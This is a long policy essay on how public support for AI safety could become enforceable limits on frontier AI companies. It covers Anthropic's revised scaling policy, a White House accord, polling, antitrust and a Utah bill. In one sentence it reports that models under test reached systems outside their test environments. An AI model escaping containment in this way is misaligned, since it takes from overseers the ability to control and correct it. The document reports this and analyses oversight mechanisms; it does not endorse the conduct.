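# Turning public and political preferences on AI safety into binding limits on AI companies

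## How AI companies make safety decisions, and what makes a limit binding

In polls, large majorities say they want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to be tested, supervised and, if necessary, stopped. But company law does not require a board of directors to act on a poll, and a politician's speech has no more legal force. A preference can make a company act against its own judgment only once someone has written it into a duty that someone can enforce. Here, a *binding limit* means a duty that a company cannot drop at will, that an outsider can enforce, and that the company would be worse off for breaching.

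The companies that matter most are the few that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laws of California and New York define frontier models as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must repeatedly decide whether to start training a more capable model, which dangers to test it for, what protections to put around it, and whether to release it.

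### Who decides

Executives make most safety decisions at AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Staff experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, which other staff criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards. The board must approve the report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

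The policy is a safety framework, a company's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version in September 2023, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's decisions are not public, which Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* identifies as a weakness.

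The board oversees the executives and can dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the directors are elected by the shareholders, who own the company and have a claim on its profits. Investors can also have influence beyond their formal powers. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, a major investor, quickly hired him to rebuild the company inside Microsoft, and many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have followed. Altman returned to OpenAI a week after his dismissal, and the directors who had voted against him eventually left (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*).

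Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the governing norm as shareholder wealth maximization, under which financial returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. The norm is strongest in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies. However, under the business judgment rule, courts generally do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with adequate information. A board that wants to hold back a risky model can therefore usually do so, but the rule equally protects a board that chooses to release it. The rule does not protect directors who knowingly have the company break the law for profit, which is one reason a statute constrains directors in a way that public opinion does not.

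Some companies have changed the basic arrangement. In a dual-class structure, founders' shares carry more votes each than shares sold to the public, so founders can control the company while owning a minority of it. Google's parent, Alphabet, has this structure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and also has unequal shares. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, offering the public one of its five classes of stock. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* put its valuation at the listing at roughly $1.7 trillion. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general matters and that an independent trust elects most of the board.

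Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that this setup could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning helps leave the company free to put safety first, but it gives no one outside the company a way to make it do so.

### The five-part test

Whether a rule takes a decision out of the company's hands depends on five things.

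1. The duty is specific. An outsider can tell from the text what the company must do, and by when. "Develop AI responsibly" fails. "Do not release a model before an outside laboratory has tested it for help with biological weapons" comes much closer.
2. Someone can detect a breach. Much of what matters happens inside the company, during training or internal use, where neither customers nor officials can see it.
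3. Someone outside has standing, the legal right to bring the case to court, or a regulator's equivalent power to enforce.
4. The sanction exceeds the gain from the breach.
5. The company cannot revoke the duty alone.

A limit must pass all five tests to be binding. A ruinous fine does nothing if nobody can discover the violation, and perfect monitoring does little if the company can withdraw its promise just before breaking it.

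The middle three parts depend on one another, and a simple inequality, the compliance condition, shows how. Let *p* be the probability that the company is caught and punished, *S* the cost of the sanction and *G* the gain from the breach. A company that looks only at money will comply when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before finishing a required safety test, and the fine for doing so is $1 million. Even if detection and punishment are certain (*p* = 1), the company gains $99 million by breaking the rule. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because *p* cannot rise above 1. To cancel the expected gain, the fine would have to be $100 million with perfect enforcement, $400 million if the authorities catch and punish one breach in four, and $2 billion if they catch and punish one in twenty.

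Real companies may be more likely to comply than this calculation implies, because executives may obey a law simply because it is the law, employees may refuse to take part in breaking it, and a scandal can do more damage than the fine. They may also be less likely to comply, because a fine that arrives after five years of litigation deters less than an immediate one, and a lead over competitors may be worth far more than a few weeks of sales. A court order that halts the release works differently from a fine, since it takes away *G* instead of adding to *S*. The condition is most useful for identifying limits that cannot work through money alone.

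### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies made their own safety promises before most AI law existed, and Anthropic's is a good one to test because its old and new wording are both public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed protections called ASL-3, which guarded against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, which would let the thief run the model. If a model still in training proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. As a last resort, it would withdraw a released model or delete the weights.

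That is fairly specific for a company's own document, and the policy even tied "comparable" capability to a measure of computing power. Detection was weaker because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. Staff could report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer was to check compliance with the procedures, but not the outcomes, about once a year. The promise failed on the remaining parts because the policy gave no outsider a way to enforce the pause, set no penalty, and let the board change the text after consulting the trust. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

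Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy is one example of self-enforcement. The company found that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, along with a few other lapses. It concluded that the risk had been minimal and extended the interval to six months, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests, but the company that broke the rule also judged the breach and rewrote the rule.

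On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general promise with narrower ones. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic still commits to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks and it has yet to match them. The policy contains no commitment to delay in the case that probably worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A revision in April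 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and this wording remains in the July 2026 version.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also cited three practical difficulties. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently say the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. By the time a slower laboratory study was complete, more powerful models existed. Second, politics in Washington had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the highest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently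 possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguard levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea as contrary to the policy's spirit.

These reasons deserve to be taken seriously. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already argued in October 2024, more than a year before, that caution at one laboratory achieves little if its rivals press ahead. But this competitive argument supports binding all the companies at once, and Anthropic largely agrees. In its new policy, it names third-party oversight of all the relevant developers as the likely best way to carry out its recommendations.

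Just Security accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard, though "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published its explanation the same day. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that a text the company can alter at any time is a plan, not a commitment. Defenders can reply that the old policy always provided for its own amendment. Under the five-part test, that reply shows that the promise was not binding, because the company alone held the power to amend it, and that power was lawful and known in advance.

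The change soon had practical consequences. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. For a similar threshold, the 2025 policy had required at least enough security to keep state-level attackers from stealing the weights. The July 2026 policy provides for company plans, outside review in some circumstances, and a duty to delay only in the two situations described above. Anthropic had also revised its definition of the threshold twice since February, in April and July.

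### The White House accord

The US government's main voluntary arrangement of 2026 involved more companies and was much shorter. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments.

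The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that, as technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

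Outside audit is the accord's most valuable element, because it lets people outside the company notice a breach. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the duty they audit is loose. It requires "robust" controls, and two honest auditors could interpret that word very differently. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so no regulator gains the power to enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Competitors do have a motive to expose one another, but they have an equally strong motive to keep the standard vague, since it applies to all of them.

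A company that ignored the accord could still lose the administration's goodwill. If it publicly said it had safeguards that it lacked, it could also face legal claims for deceiving customers or investors. But those claims punish the false statement rather than the missing safeguard, so a company can generally avoid them by announcing that its policy has changed.

### What voluntary promises achieve

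The promises still have some value, partly because companies can adopt and revise them quickly. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, two years before California enacted its frontier AI law, and revised it four times between April and July 2026. Not all of those revisions loosened the policy; one gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

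Promises can also change what a company builds. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the full ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. Even the non-binding roadmap has produced results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match everyone in its reward program for outside testers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported reaching the goal in October 2026. These are the company's own assessments, but they describe particular systems and dates that outsiders can follow up on.

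Published safety frameworks may have their most lasting effect on the law. They give legislators wording to use and make it harder for companies to call a requirement impossible when they already claim to meet it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research organization GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers who borrow from voluntary texts face a trade-off, because once a state can fine a company for departing from its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic notes that its roadmap gives the public much more detail than existing legislation requires. It can probably be this open because missing a goal would only embarrass it.

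## Finding out what the public wants

Legislators who want to replace voluntary promises with a law usually cite a poll. A poll can support their case if the majority holds up when another pollster asks, when the question mentions a trade-off, and when respondents hear a fair version of the opposing argument. By that standard, Americans' support for mandatory safety testing of the most powerful AI models is well established. It is much less clear how strict they want the rules to be and what they would give up for them.

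### The main surveys of 2026

The year's most detailed survey is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. Respondents chose mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models over no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred standards to a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%.

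Of the sponsors discussed here, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) most clearly presses for regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026), a release on a January survey of competitive House districts, says voters "want lawmakers to act". This advocacy is a reason to read AIPI's questions closely, and it publishes them in full.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports even larger majorities. The survey company, which sponsored the poll itself, questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Support was 89% both for making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems and for independent review before deployment, and 80% for letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

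The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults said too little, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). In June and July, 68% said too little and 8% said too much, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The three-point rise could be due to chance. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, as did 58% of Republicans.

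In May, a Democratic and a Republican firm together polled 1,002 registered voters for Fox News (2026), and 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

AIPI used opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Pollsters can weight these samples to match the electorate's age and education, but people who volunteer for online surveys may still differ from everyone else, and the margin of error does not capture that difference. Annenberg and Fox News used random selection and also found clear majorities for more government action, so AIPI's use of opt-in panels probably does not explain the direction of its result.

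### How the wording changes the answer

The size of the majority depends heavily on the question. These are some of AIPI's results from the same survey:

| What AIPI asked | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release, with an argument on each side | 71% | 13% |
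| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks, with an argument on each side | 59% | 23% |

People tend to agree with a statement that sounds sensible, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. The off-switch question has this weakness. In another AIPI item, 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. They may have been endorsing the warning, the remedy or both.

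The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says it paired most policy options with their strongest objection, but it did not do so in the question on which 78% favored guardrails. As worded in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the guardrails option mentions bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but neither option mentions slower innovation or any other drawback of regulation. Where AIPI did state an objection, between 59% and 71% favored oversight. That range, still a large majority, is a better basis for legislation than 78%.

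Support for a proposal depends as much on the alternative offered as on the objection. The temporary ban on more powerful AI won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was guardrails. Campaigners and opponents could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them, but the 21% is more relevant because a legislature can always choose ordinary safety rules. Support for banning local data centers fell in the same way, from 57% to 38%, when AIPI changed the alternative from data centers with no AI rules to data centers with AI guardrails.

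*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, Gallup) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is better evidence than Fox News' finding that 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, because Gallup stated the trade-off more directly and few people will reject the public interest in the abstract. But Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted or how much delay they would accept, so respondents could have had in mind anything from six weeks to a decade.

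Many respondents also know little about the subject. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% had heard little or nothing about AI. Verasight's published answers on test results add up to 100% with no unsure responses, but when Verasight let respondents say they were unsure, between 33% and 56% did. The 89% can still be a real preference, since people can want food inspections without knowing how to run one, but it gives little information about what the inspection should contain.

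Verasight also found that 49% of respondents thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, while 16% thought the company should and 35% were not sure. A company that agrees its model is too dangerous will usually hold it back without an order, so a power to block models matters mainly when the two sides disagree. The 49% may therefore be a more realistic measure of support for using the power than the 80% who approved of it in principle.

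### Whom the public trusts

Most people prefer the government to the companies when a pollster offers only those two, but outside experts are more popular than either. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. These answers fit fairly well with a law that has outside experts do the testing and a public authority make the decision.

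That trust is weak, however. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 RAND survey that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among the named options, public-private and multinational partnerships together drew more than half of the choices, ahead of both private firms and the US government. The question was about running AI rather than regulating it, so the answers are only indirect evidence of whom people would trust as a regulator.

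Annenberg found in the spring that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, with 33% unsure. Most respondents in AIPI's survey would still let states regulate. Half would allow it until Congress acts, another 20% would let states set their own rules, and only 16% would bar them from regulating.

### Support and salience

A voter can sincerely favor a rule and never think about it when choosing a candidate. Salience is the weight voters give an issue in that choice, and for AI it looks low. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the November midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI last among the issues that drove people's votes,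 at 1%. The same respondents still ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

Exit polls appear to contradict this. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called data centers "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half.

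The difference comes largely from what voters were asked. They can call any number of issues a major factor, so an issue can matter to 56% of voters and be the top concern of only 3%. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to the CBS News (2026) overview of its exit polls. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

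The 56% also refers to data centers, not to the safety of AI models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The two subjects overlap, since CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centers in their communities. But someone who votes against a data center because of its noise and water use may not support testing AI models for bioweapons risk.

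Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living.

Even a popular rule may move few votes when salience is low, as a rough calculation shows. In a district with 100,000 voters, 80,000 might support a rule, but if 3% choose mainly on AI, that is only 3,000 people. Most of them would probably have backed the same candidate anyway. If one in five switches sides, 600 votes move from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by 1,200 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. With Cygnal's 1% instead of 3%, the change is 0.4 points. Either could decide a very close race, but most members of Congress could safely ignore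 a change that small.

### Letting people hear the arguments

Deliberative methods try to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about a question. In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from and question experts on different sides, discuss the choices for several days and vote on recommendations. They can work through trade-offs that would have to fit into one sentence in a poll, and they can give reasons and even draft wording. However, the group is small, and the organizers' choice of experts can influence the result. Members also learn far more than the voters they represent, so their conclusions may not match public opinion on election day.

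The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a lighter method that reaches more people. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 adults online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read briefings on proposals before Congress, rated arguments for and against them, and then judged the proposals. Experts from each side had checked that the material was accurate and balanced and made the strongest case for each position.

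One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in healthcare, hiring, banking and criminal justice, to pass a government test for legal violations, bias and security weaknesses before use. Opponents argued that so much caution would hurt innovation and that the private sector could deal with risks faster than the government. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, including that prevention is better than reacting after serious harm.

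In the end 79% favored the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The program had found 81% support in 2024. Similar majorities wanted the government to audit AI programs already in use (78%) and wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained them (74%).

Most respondents accepted that the downsides were real and still wanted the test, which counters the complaint that people support regulation only because nobody has told them the downsides. But unlike members of an assembly, they did not discuss the proposals with one another or question witnesses. The sample also came from opt-in panels. The 79% does not transfer directly to frontier AI, because a hiring program that discriminates is a more familiar danger than a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon.

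### From a poll answer to a draft law

A Verasight survey found 80% support for something very close to letting the government block a dangerous model. A legislator who wanted to enact that idea would have to settle several things that the survey question left open.

The law must first define which models it covers. Verasight asked about "an AI system", which could mean a frontier model or a small program that recommends films. Other questions, including AIPI's, refer to the most advanced or most powerful systems, so polls support starting with those. Polls cannot settle whether the threshold should be 10^26 computing operations, because that depends on which models have dangerous abilities, which hardly any respondent could judge.

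It must also say what the government can block. Verasight asked about release, which leaves out models that a company already sells or uses only internally. The off-switch question is even less specific. AIPI acknowledges that the question named no mechanism, and lists three possibilities: controlling access to specialized chips, restricting or withdrawing access to the model, and cutting off a data center's power or network. A poll could test support for each, but engineers would have to say which would work.

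The hardest question is what evidence should be enough. The phrase "found to pose a risk" assumes that somebody has already made the finding. Polls can help drafters choose which dangers to cover. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Those shares measure how likely people think each danger is, but a drafter may reasonably cover an unlikely danger if it would be catastrophic.

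The drafter also has to decide how many mistakes to accept. If 2 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the government would on average block 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones. About three-quarters of the blocked models would be safe. Some people would accept that to avoid a catastrophe, and others would consider it an unacceptable burden. A poll or an assembly can measure how the public feels about this trade-off, but the test's error rates can only be established by experiment.

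The law also needs a rule for inconclusive test results, like those from Anthropic's quick biology tests. It could let a company release its model unless the government proves it dangerous, or block the release until the company proves it safe. In AIPI's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That favors putting the burden of proof on the company, but the question only asked people to agree or disagree and mentioned no drawbacks.

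Polls are most useful for finding out who the public wants to make decisions about AI safety. They show support for testing by independent experts and, less clearly, for giving the government the final decision. They do not show which agency should make that decision or what a court should review.

The polls provide almost no evidence about how long people think a block should last. The ban AIPI asked about would have run until research proved more powerful systems safe, which might take a month or never happen. A short block could expire before the tests are finished, while an open-ended one could put a company out of business because of a mistaken test result.

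A first draft of a rule might read: "If an approved independent laboratory finds that a frontier model would substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the agency may prohibit its release for up to 90 days." Polls show that the public supports independent testing and a role for government, and is concerned about weapons. Drafters must look elsewhere to define "frontier model" and "substantially" and to choose the 90-day limit. California is considering a shutdown power that would raise many of the same questions.

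The legislator could then ask the public a harder question: "An independent laboratory says a new AI model could help people make biological weapons. The company disagrees. Should the government be able to delay the model for 90 days, even if most of the models it delays turn out to be safe and a foreign competitor may release a similar one first?" Support would probably be well below 80%, but it would be for something close to the actual law.

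## Why public views do not reach company decisions by themselves

Public support for safety testing does not change what an AI company does until someone with power over the company acts on it. Shareholders, customers, rival companies and legislators all have some of that power, but each has reasons not to use it.

### Shareholders, customers and public consultations

Directors answer to shareholders, and an ordinary citizen who wants a vote has to buy shares. At Anthropic's listing valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion, a 0.01% stake would cost about $170 million, and the founders could still outvote its holder on most matters. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants to require large AI companies to obtain a federal charter and to have a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each board. Her plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced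 as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Customers can threaten to leave a company over safety, but they would have to know when its safety was poor. Economists use the term "credence quality" for something a buyer cannot judge even after using the product, such as whether a mechanic's repair was necessary. The safety of a frontier model is largely a credence quality. A subscriber sees the model's answers but cannot see whether the company finished testing it for weapons risks or kept it contained during training. Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people other than the customer. Someone who moves to a more careful company bears all the inconvenience of switching but receives a tiny share of the added safety, so there is little reason to expect many people to switch. Large business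 customers could demand audits in their contracts, though they would probably ask about the security of their own data first.

Some companies have consulted the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude's "constitution", and Meta piloted citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor (2024) object in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the company still chooses the questions and decides which recommendations are feasible. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners said consultations were quick, covered narrow matters, and seldom took place when a company was deciding what to build. Such consultations can improve a product without giving the public any say in whether the company trains a more dangerous model.

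Cohen and Suzor argue that the public also needs ways to challenge a decision after the company has made it. That requires groups that can organize, a separation of powers so that the company does not judge its own case, and information from independent sources.

### Why companies do not slow down together

Executives may share the public's worries and still find it too expensive to act alone. Suppose that two companies would each earn $10 billion in a year, before the costs of pausing and of accidents. A pause for more testing costs a company $1 billion. If only one company pauses, it also loses $4 billion of business to the other. Accidents cost each company $3 billion on average if both hurry, $2 billion if one hurries and nothing if both pause. The first company's profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

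| | Second company hurries | Second company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| First company hurries | 7 | 12 |
| First company pauses | 3 | 9 |

Each company earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn $7 billion, although both would earn $9 billion if they paused together. The table leaves out harm to everyone else. That harm strengthens the public's case for a pause but doesn't change either company's calculation. A company with a long lead would lose less business by pausing, which fits the promise Anthropic retained in its 2026 policy to delay in some circumstances if it is well ahead.

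US antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

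The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lawyer objects to "private self-serving agreements" among the companies that stand to profit. This concern is reasonable, since companies that set their own limits can choose ones that serve their interests.

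The suit may well fail. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement, and three executives welcoming a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Hindustan Times reports that senior employees signed it, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes it to the laboratories. A company's signature would be better evidence of the company's commitment than its employees' signatures.

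An agreement among the companies might violate antitrust law even if they meant it to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense and told them to take such arguments to Congress. An agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to train them. Successful plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $600 million, so a 10% chance of losing the case would mean an expected cost of $60 million.

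Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Tom's Hardware reports that President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". Even a friendlier administration could offer only limited protection on its own, because a Justice Department promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs. Congress could write an exemption that does bind them. It could also require every company to meet the same safety standard, so that companies would not need an agreement with their competitors.

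### Why legislators hear some groups more than others

Legislators do answer to voters, but large groups with a common interest often lose to small ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety law would be worth $20 to each of 250 million adults, or $5 billion in total, and would cost four companies $500 million each, or $2 billion in total. A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign for the law makes no noticeable difference to the outcome and would benefit from the law even without donating, while a company with $500 million at stake can profitably hire a team of lobbyists.

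Large groups do sometimes organize, and Olson's theory does not fully explain how. The political scientist Jack Walker found in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) that citizens' groups often depend on patrons, such as foundations and wealthy individuals. Supporters of AI regulation also have patrons. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. This money gives a scattered public a voice in campaigns, but the donors decide which kinds of regulation to promote.

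Public attention also affects whether businesses get the rules they want. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise and left many decisions to informal groups in which business was well represented. When an issue became prominent, politicians had more reason to overrule managers. By this account, frontier AI companies should have an advantage, because they know more than anyone else about their models and voters mostly choose candidates on other grounds. However, Eileen Keller's *Noisy Business Politics* (2018) argues that business groups can also win when an issue is prominent, by tying their interests to those of the wider economy.

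In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure who influences US policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government had made each change within four years. They compared the results with the views of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale and major interest groups. When they included all three in one statistical model, high-income people and interest groups had substantial influence, while middle-income people had almost none.

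Critics have seriously weakened that last finding. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually agree, so it is hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that the model could greatly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. These figures do not show that the two groups have equal influence, because counting only majorities treats a narrow disagreement like a wide one. They do make rule by the rich a poor summary of the data.

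The same study found that even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This result is more useful here because it shows a bias toward the status quo without separating the preferences of rich and middle-income people. The proposals predate modern AI, so the 43% is at best a rough guide to the chances of a popular AI bill. But it suggests that majorities as large as those in the AI polls would often lose, even without unusual opposition.

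### Utah's HB 286

A Utah bill shows how quickly apparent agreement can disappear. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These larger companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could be expected to access. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

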